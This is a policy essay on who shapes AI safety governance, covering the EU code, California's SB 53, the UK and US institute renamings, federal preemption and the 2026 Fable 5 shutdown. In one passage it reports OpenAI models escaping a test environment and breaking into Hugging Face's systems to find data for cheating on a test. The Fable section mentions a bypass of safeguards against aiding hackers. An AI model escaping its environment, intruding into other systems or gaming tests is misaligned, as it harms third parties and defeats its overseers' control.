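Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The code lists this risk, so the company cannot dismiss it as irrelevant. Staff write scenarios of how an attack might happen and test the model. In one kind of test, some beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and others attempt it without. If 20 of 50 succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it (invented figures), the model has doubled the success rate.

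The company compares such results with risk tiers, which it must already have defined in terms of measurable capabilities. If the model reaches a tier where the existing safeguards are inadequate, the company has to add better ones or hold the model back. Testers need qualifications such as a PhD, peer-reviewed publications or three years' relevant work. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators with similar expertise. These rules give microbiologists, security specialists and test designers a clear role.

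Suppose the same model translates so well that thousands of translators lose most of their income. The company has to consider economic security when it compiles its list, but it can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models because smaller ones also translate well, and the translators' complaint may go no further.

If the company takes up the complaint, its staff will struggle to test for the harm. They can measure translation quality, but customers also want high scores. The loss of income depends on how many publishers switch to the model, what they pay for human editing and whether translators can find other work. Nobody can observe any of this in a model before its release. The code lists interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather information, so the company may talk to translators, but it can choose other methods. Most of the code's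 examples of safeguards, such as filtering outputs or training a model to refuse requests, would help translators only by making the model worse at translating.

The code makes someone responsible for harms that evaluators can test for before release, but usually not for harms that appear only across an economy. Labor ministries and unions can still respond to harm to translators, but they will have to wait for employment figures, and by then publishers may have reorganized their work around the model.

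Testability does not explain the whole list, however. The drafters removed discrimination from the required risks, although evaluators can test for some of it by giving a model the same job application under different names. They kept manipulation of a whole population, which is much harder to test in advance. Their focus on dangers specific to the most advanced models probably mattered too, since older and smaller models also discriminate. Other European laws already prohibit much discrimination, which may have made its removal easier to accept.

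### California's definition of catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

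An AI agent that attacked a hospital network on its own and killed 51 patients would meet this definition. Sixty suicides, each after a separate conversation with a chatbot, would fall outside it because they would not be a single incident. If 20,000 translators each lost $60,000 in income, the $1.2 billion total would not count either, because lost wages are not property damage and translation is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Other laws might offer help in both cases, but the companies' duties under SB 53 would not cover them.

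An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people and required outside audits from 2030. Legislators lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped the audit requirement. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public may also report incidents, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

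A separate part of SB 53 aims to give more people access to the computers AI research needs. It provides for a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Labor organizations would have three seats, and ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest representatives would have another three. Unlike the safety duties, this part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

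California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A California city could therefore no longer do everything that Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977, when it set its own safety rules for recombinant DNA research. Companies avoid having to follow different rules in each city, but residents lose a local forum where they could have addressed safety themselves.

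The table compares the main harms in these documents. The two international reports impose no duties, so their columns show only whether a harm has its own heading.

| Harm | 2025 report | 2026 report | EU safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Heading | Heading | Required | Covered above threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Heading | Heading | Required | Covered above threshold if the model acts without oversight |
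| Loss of control | Heading | Heading | Required | Covered above threshold |
| Manipulation | Heading | Heading | Required | Not covered |
| Labor market | Heading | Heading | Example to consider, as economic security | Not covered |
| Human autonomy | No heading | Heading | Not named | Not covered |
| Market concentration | Heading | No heading | Example to consider, as concentration of power | Not covered |
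| Research gap between countries | Heading | No heading | Not named | Not covered |
| Bias or discrimination | Heading | No heading | Example to consider | Not covered |
| Environment | Heading | No heading | Example to consider | Not covered |
| Privacy | Heading | No heading | Example to consider | Not covered |
| Copyright | Heading | No heading | Separate chapter of the code | Not covered |

### Dobbe's system-safety response

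Some safety specialists object to using model tests to establish safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) appeared a week after the first international report and criticized it from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organizations together. Dobbe drew on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety is a property of a whole system.

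Dobbe mainly objects that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component does what its designers intended, but it can still do harm. For example, an official can use an accurate facial recognition system to persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

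Dobbe notes that the report's glossary defines a "system" as AI models combined with other components, such as filters and user interfaces, but leaves out the people who use it, their training and their work rules. If a tired nurse follows a chatbot's bad advice about a dose, this definition directs attention to the chatbot's answer, although the hospital could also prevent an injury by requiring a second nurse to check the dose or by forbidding chatbots on the ward. Dobbe thinks "safe general-purpose AI" is contradictory, because nobody can specify what safety requires without knowing where people will use a model. He would prefer simpler software for many dangerous jobs.

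This is good advice for a hospital, which can control its staff and choose its software. It helps less with a criminal who wants to make a weapon, because no institution supervises how he works. Once a company lets anyone download a model, it may be unable to intervene later. Testing the model before release makes sense for such cases, though it cannot show that every use will be safe.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, extends Dobbe's argument to the question of who should manage the risks. It compares current policy to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The government built a $14.5 billion flood control system after the levees failed in New Orleans, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay accepts that AI companies have necessary expertise, but says they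 should involve outsiders who understand the places where people use AI.

Dobbe and the Knight essay would both broaden the discussion of safety, giving nurses, accident investigators and hospital managers more to say than they have under the EU code. Someone who objects to who owns the chatbot would benefit less, because a hospital can be safe regardless of who profits from the chatbot.

### Risk as a property of models

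How people describe an accident can also affect who is held responsible for it. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that treating risk as something inside a model leaves AI companies and technical evaluators to manage it. News reports described a "rogue" agent after OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find data that would help them cheat on a test.

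An independent investigation excluded OpenAI's governance from its scope but described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent from the experiment reach the internet in May. Domino and Weedon are right that the word "rogue" draws attention away from these decisions. But the model's behavior also needed explaining, since OpenAI had not told it to attack anyone, and technical evaluators were best able to explain it.

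Companies' own documents may encourage this vagueness about responsibility. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzes 75 safety documents from three AI companies and finds that they assign responsibility to the companies themselves, users and governments but leave unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong. The study relies on interpretation and does not test how readers or officials respond to this language.

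### Lessons from nuclear governance

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear technology for ways to govern AI. It sorts them into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly new. They recommend setting acceptable risk levels in advance, making developers prove that they meet them, and creating a strong regulator modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

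Hatz argues that nuclear analogies can be useful for AI without providing a policy to copy, although critics often object that software is too different from uranium. The analogies can supply concepts, such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show how such proposals can fail. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union rejected a US proposal for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study in the review concludes that other countries will similarly resist an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

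That lesson is about distribution, and some of the proposals Hatz covers would share the benefits of AI between countries. Another study considers who should pay for an AI catastrophe, as Congress considered who should pay for a nuclear accident in 1957. But Hatz's account of domestic regulation does not mention the state utility commissions, which could refuse a reactor without proving it dangerous. She selected works about AI risks or governance, so researchers may have considered these commissions elsewhere. Still, someone who learned about nuclear governance only from these lessons would know much more about the NRC than about the state commissions, where economic objections had succeeded.

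### The case for measurable thresholds

Measurable thresholds are more practical than broad principles because officials can enforce them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10<sup>26</sup>. A company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training, and an inspector with the right records can check it. No inspector could check whether a company had kept a promise as vague as the Asilomar principle on sharing prosperity.

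Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on whistleblowers, reporters and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so each penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly revenue.

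Another problem is who chooses the numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought a technical expert's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Their history is somewhat too favorable to nuclear regulation, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's unelected commissioners chose its safety goals. California's elected legislators did choose the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but each company sets its own thresholds for when a model is capable enough to pose that risk. EU companies also define their own risk tiers.

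Governments can enforce numerical rules that concern distribution rather than danger. Congress, for example, capped what older patients pay for insulin at $35. A legislature could similarly require AI companies to pay a fixed share of their revenue into a fund for displaced workers, and accountants could check the payments. The need for enforcement helps explain why officials like numbers, but not why they have mostly chosen to count operations, deaths and dangerous capabilities.

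### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Once a model is on the market, the EU code chapter reproduced by the Future of Life Institute generally requires the company to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can also read any written reasoning the model produces. The company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules.

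The company chooses these evaluators itself, using criteria it must publish. For tests before release, it must look for evaluators who know the particular risk well and have experience testing models. If it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code gives outsiders access mostly to models and test data. This gives them a better chance of finding problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to discuss, but they may not see the human decisions that concern Domino and Weedon. A labor economist might want similar access to find out which jobs a new model could replace. She would probably qualify only if the company had already concluded that job losses were a systemic risk.

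### A limit on perplexity

The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A regulator could instead set a limit on some measure of the model's performance. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text before seeing it, and *N* is the number of pieces. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words it then read. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, its uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for companies' models.

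The measure is attractive because it gives a single number for a given text, it tends to improve as models become more capable, and developers already calculate it during training. Companies could therefore tell that a model was approaching a limit before they finished it.

A score for predicting text leaves out much of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. These can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could also deliberately lower its model's score by leaving out training text that resembles the test, without weakening most of the model's other abilities.

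People outside the field can understand perplexity without much trouble. The residents on the Cambridge review board mastered harder material in four months. But to check a company's perplexity figure, they would need the test text and the probabilities the model assigned to it. They would also need another way to decide how capable an AI should be allowed to become, because that can't be determined from a perplexity score.

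## From AI safety to national security, 2025 to 2026

On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would study "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

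The UK AI Security Institute's partners would include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, named no partner that dealt with discrimination, jobs or consumers.

He sent the work on bias to two other programs in his department, a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a program on "AI assurance", which means checking that organizations use AI responsibly. Neither was a close substitute for the institute. The competition paid for ways to reduce bias in particular uses of AI, and did not give anyone early access to the most advanced models. It had offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million.

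Kyle denied that much had changed. He told Parliament the same day that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been security from the start. Most of the staff may well have worked on security, but the institute's job had also included social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* points out that when Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore "all the risks", including "social harms like bias and misinformation". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

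Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. A security framing fits such a case badly, because there was no adversary and a government agency caused the harm.

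The institute had reasons beyond its new name for dropping bias. That same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Meyer saw the institute's new mission as part of a British effort to align with President Trump, whose administration opposed diversity programs.

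Kyle's letter contradicts Meyer's further view that the institute had stopped working on the possibility that people would lose control of AI. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Bias researchers therefore lost their place in the institute because of the renaming, but safety researchers did not.

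On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Although the new name left out security, the center was given security work. It would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI systems. It would also oppose foreign regulation that it considered a burden on American companies. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". A year later, his department took an American company's best models offline on national security grounds.

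The Trump administration kept the subject of bias but changed its meaning. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had removed mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". The same phrase appeared nine months later in an executive order against state AI laws.

### Executive Order 14365

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11 Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, by executive order. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) summarizes the order, and the Federal Register has the full text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard so that American companies can win a race against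 the country's adversaries.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, withhold part of the federal broadband funding of states that had them. Other agencies could consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. A state could therefore lose funding even if no judge had found its law invalid.

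The order also directed White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal had to spare laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

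How a state law is labeled can still determine whether the state keeps its authority. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and to remind minors to take a break every three hours. The reminders are clearly child safety rules, but the suicide procedure protects adults as well as minors, so federal officials could argue that it falls outside the child safety exemption. A legislator who wants to protect adults too therefore has a reason to present the whole law as child protection, much as California had presented its reactor moratorium as an economic measure.

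Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. Supporters considered it a consumer protection and civil rights law, but the order singled it out as a law that might force models to give false results. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, contrasted "protections, such as child safety and transparency" with "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

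Laws against discrimination do not always make a model less accurate. The American hospital software described earlier had rated Black patients as healthier than they were, so removing its bias made it more accurate. But if a bank's software accurately predicts who will repay a loan, a law that made the bank approve every group at the same rate might force it to ignore some of those predictions. Colorado did not require equal rates, although its definition of discrimination included unlawful differences in impact.

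The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, used the same idea to argue that federal law can preempt state AI laws. Under its theory, a state that makes a company change a model's truthful answers is making the company deceive customers. Federal law forbids that deception, so the state law must give way. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement along these lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

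By then Colorado had already weakened its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, and on May 14, before any court had ruled on it, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason for the change, since the legislature had postponed the original act in August 2025, months before the order.

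ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after Trump's warning, other states were increasingly regulating AI.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

The Trump administration imposed the most severe restriction yet on an American model while it was trying to stop states from burdening AI companies. On June 2, 2026, Trump had ordered agencies to design by August 1 a voluntary system for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to partners in a program called Glasswing (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

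Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reportedly found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against helping hackers, and the government learned of it. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy recounts tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

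At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

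The government did not publish the legal basis for the directive. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on its export control regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public notice and comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

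Rozenshtein found this authority plausible but uncertain. A model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, fit the idea of an export fairly well. But a customer who sends questions to Fable over the internet never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Controlling only the weights would barely have affected customers, but it would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

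The government published no evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and no specific explanation of the security concern. It had reviewed a demonstration, which it said revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said it refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest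 in describing the flaw as minor.

Officials had a good reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it could have helped attackers. But the department could have disclosed its standard for how serious a weakness must be before it shuts a model down, without explaining how to exploit this one.

Anthropic could negotiate with the officials who had issued the order, but there was no public process for appealing it. The 2018 export control law also exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, and eventually more than 100, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process". They argued that Fable was not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the order had taken a useful tool from the people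 who defend computer networks.

The German broadcaster DW reported that the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again in late June. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, writing that Anthropic "no longer required" a license (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists the directive as in force from June 12 to June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos stayed restricted to approved American organizations.

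Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Lazar and Nelson had asked in 2023 on whose terms AI should be safe. Lutnick's statement did not mention the interests of Fable's users in other countries.

Rozenshtein called the directive "standardless" and urged Congress to write a proper licensing law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes rules for such a law. They would still allow a shutdown like Fable's, but the government would have to publish its criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before shutting down any widely used model. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

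### Federal preemption in December 2026

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The White House published a framework for one in March. In June it began negotiating a trade in which Congress would block state AI laws and in return get federal rules on children's online safety, digital replicas of real people and age verification (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free speech groups objected. At about the same time, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

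The bills in Congress differ in how much state authority over AI they would remove. A House draft released in June would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. In July its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state laws.

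Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess the largest developers and would preempt state laws in the same three areas. It would also make a model hard to block, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that met the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

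After the June shutdown, the company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft overcorrected. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might cause the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department would presumably raise that harm itself, but it would have to prove its case quickly in a technical field where the company knows more.

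Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law.

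The table compares what would happen to different kinds of state law under three of these plans.

| State law | Proposal required by the 2025 order | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of children from chatbots | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ban on discrimination by AI | At risk; the order criticizes Colorado's | Survives for companies that use AI; less clear for developers | Survives as a civil rights law |
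| Outside audits for catastrophic risk | Gives way if too burdensome | Gives way | Gives way |
| Limits on data centers | Survives | Outside the three areas | Outside the three areas |

Both bills would limit state authority over catastrophic risk more than over most other subjects. A state could no longer require its own audits, but it could probably still tax AI companies to support displaced workers, because a tax is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. This resembles the 1983 ruling that let states regulate the economics of nuclear power but not its safety. The June draft's broader ban might have covered a tax aimed at developers.

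The FRONTIER Act may now change in the states' favor. Democrats won the House in November and take control in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Under a hypothetical federal law giving companies 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30.

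Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required companies to publish the weaknesses testers find in their models, outsiders could check the companies' work, but hackers could read the same reports. Nobody would know whether such a law survived until someone decided whether it was more protective.

Amodei again asked Congress for federal rules in a public letter around the beginning of December, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

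### Who lost authority

The June decision involved far fewer people than the Bletchley summit. The British government chose the guests at Bletchley, but it invited critics of the industry and published a declaration afterward. In June, a few officials acted on a report from one company about another. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. They had no way to object, and the first organizations to get Mythos back were American.

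The shift from safety to national security changed less for people whose objections the safety framing had already left out. A translator who feared for her income had little say under the EU code and none in the Fable negotiations. People with a recognized role in judging safety lost more influence. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the White House had the same kind of expertise as the cryptographers who defeated the Clipper Chip. But Matt Blaze, one of those cryptographers, could test the chip itself, while the cybersecurity experts had to dispute evidence that the government had not published.

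The position of AI safety researchers is more mixed. In Britain they kept an institute with money and access to new models, and it helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. In the United States, Trump's June 2 order had the National Security Agency set the threshold for government review through classified tests, and gave only a supporting role to the standards agency that houses CAISI. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded, with no confirmed director and no power to restrict a model. The Council wants CAISI to lead the reviews, partly because a standards agency is more open than an intelligence agency.

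More testing would not have settled the dispute over Fable, because the two sides disagreed about whether a narrow weakness was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly, and that narrower weaknesses were probably unavoidable. Amazon's finding was compatible with both statements. Testers had never had the authority to decide whether a weakness justified withdrawal. Congress may give them more influence, since both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require companies to use outside evaluators.

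Urgency could explain why officials acted in one afternoon, but not why they still had not published a standard when they lifted the controls 18 days later. Hostility toward Anthropic may also explain the order. In March the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. If hostility was the motive, the security framing still mattered, because it let officials act without giving public reasons. A safety regulator hostile to a company would normally have to publish its findings and defend them in court.

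## Does the safety framing exclude distributive and cultural questions?

Critics of AI policy often claim that people who treat AI as a safety problem systematically leave out jobs, ownership and culture. This is a strong claim, because "systematically" means that bodies working separately make the same omissions and that the safety framing causes them. The framing is not the cause if money, lobbying or a statute would have kept these questions out anyway.

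The omissions recur to some extent. The Bletchley agenda, the EU code and California's SB 53 all included little or nothing about job losses, though the International AI Safety Report had a heading for them. The cause is harder to establish. The evidence suggests that the choice of topic affects who is heard, but officials who discuss AI as a source of growth have left out many of the same people.

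### Who gets invited

Between September and December 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" for 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). The forums were close to an experiment, because the hosts, the law and the lobbyists stayed much the same while the topic changed. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists who attended. The table counts the labor union guests at every forum after the first, which was a general session attended mostly by well-known technology executives.

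| Topic of the forum | Guests | From unions |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 21 | 1 |
| Workforce | 15 | 5 |
| High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 1 |
| Elections | 18 | 0 |
| Privacy and liability | 16 | 1 |
| Transparency and copyright | 19 | 3 |
| "Doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 1 |
| National security | 21 | 1 |

As with the imagined waste plant, who was invited to the forums depended on the question being discussed. A third of the guests at the workforce forum came from unions, representing nurses, electricians, hotel staff and others. The doomsday forum had one union guest, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions.

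But the doomsday forum was typical of the rest. Outside the workforce session, unions had 8 of 128 places, or 1 in 16, close to the 1 in 17 at the doomsday forum. The innovation forum, whose guests included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, had one union guest out of 21, again Ballantyne. The senators gave workers their own session and mostly left them out of the others, whatever the subject.

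The drawback of a separate session is that its guests may have no part in the other discussions. Union leaders at the workforce forum could ask for the right to bargain over AI, but none of that forum's guests attended the doomsday forum five weeks later, which discussed regulatory bodies and thresholds for acceptable risk.

Some critics suspect that AI companies promote talk of extinction to distract officials from present harms. The doomsday forum is some evidence against this. Schumer asked each guest for a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said afterward that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, Miller reports. Companies that wanted to spread fear would be unlikely to have answered zero, though Russell campaigns on extreme risks and did not give a count.

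The Senate's public hearings had a similar mix of people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In the paper's text, ten of sixteen participants come from industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. By the appendix's categories, eight worked for technology companies and five more had past or partial ties to them. No witness came from a union. Three witnesses with a financial grievance against AI companies spoke for news publishers and broadcasters, but they represented owners.

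Leach found that witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead because they carry American values. The paper quotes examples but does not count how often each idea came up. None of the three is a safety argument. A senator who expects AI to cure cancer for everyone has less reason to ask who will own the cure. If Leach is right, promises of benefit may do more than talk of danger to keep questions of distribution off the agenda.

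A later hearing fits this explanation. In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee deliberately moved away from doomsday scenarios in a session whose title began "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes industry witnesses who presented AI as a way to fill labor shortages. This change in framing would not have made the subcommittee more likely to hear from a translator worried about her income.

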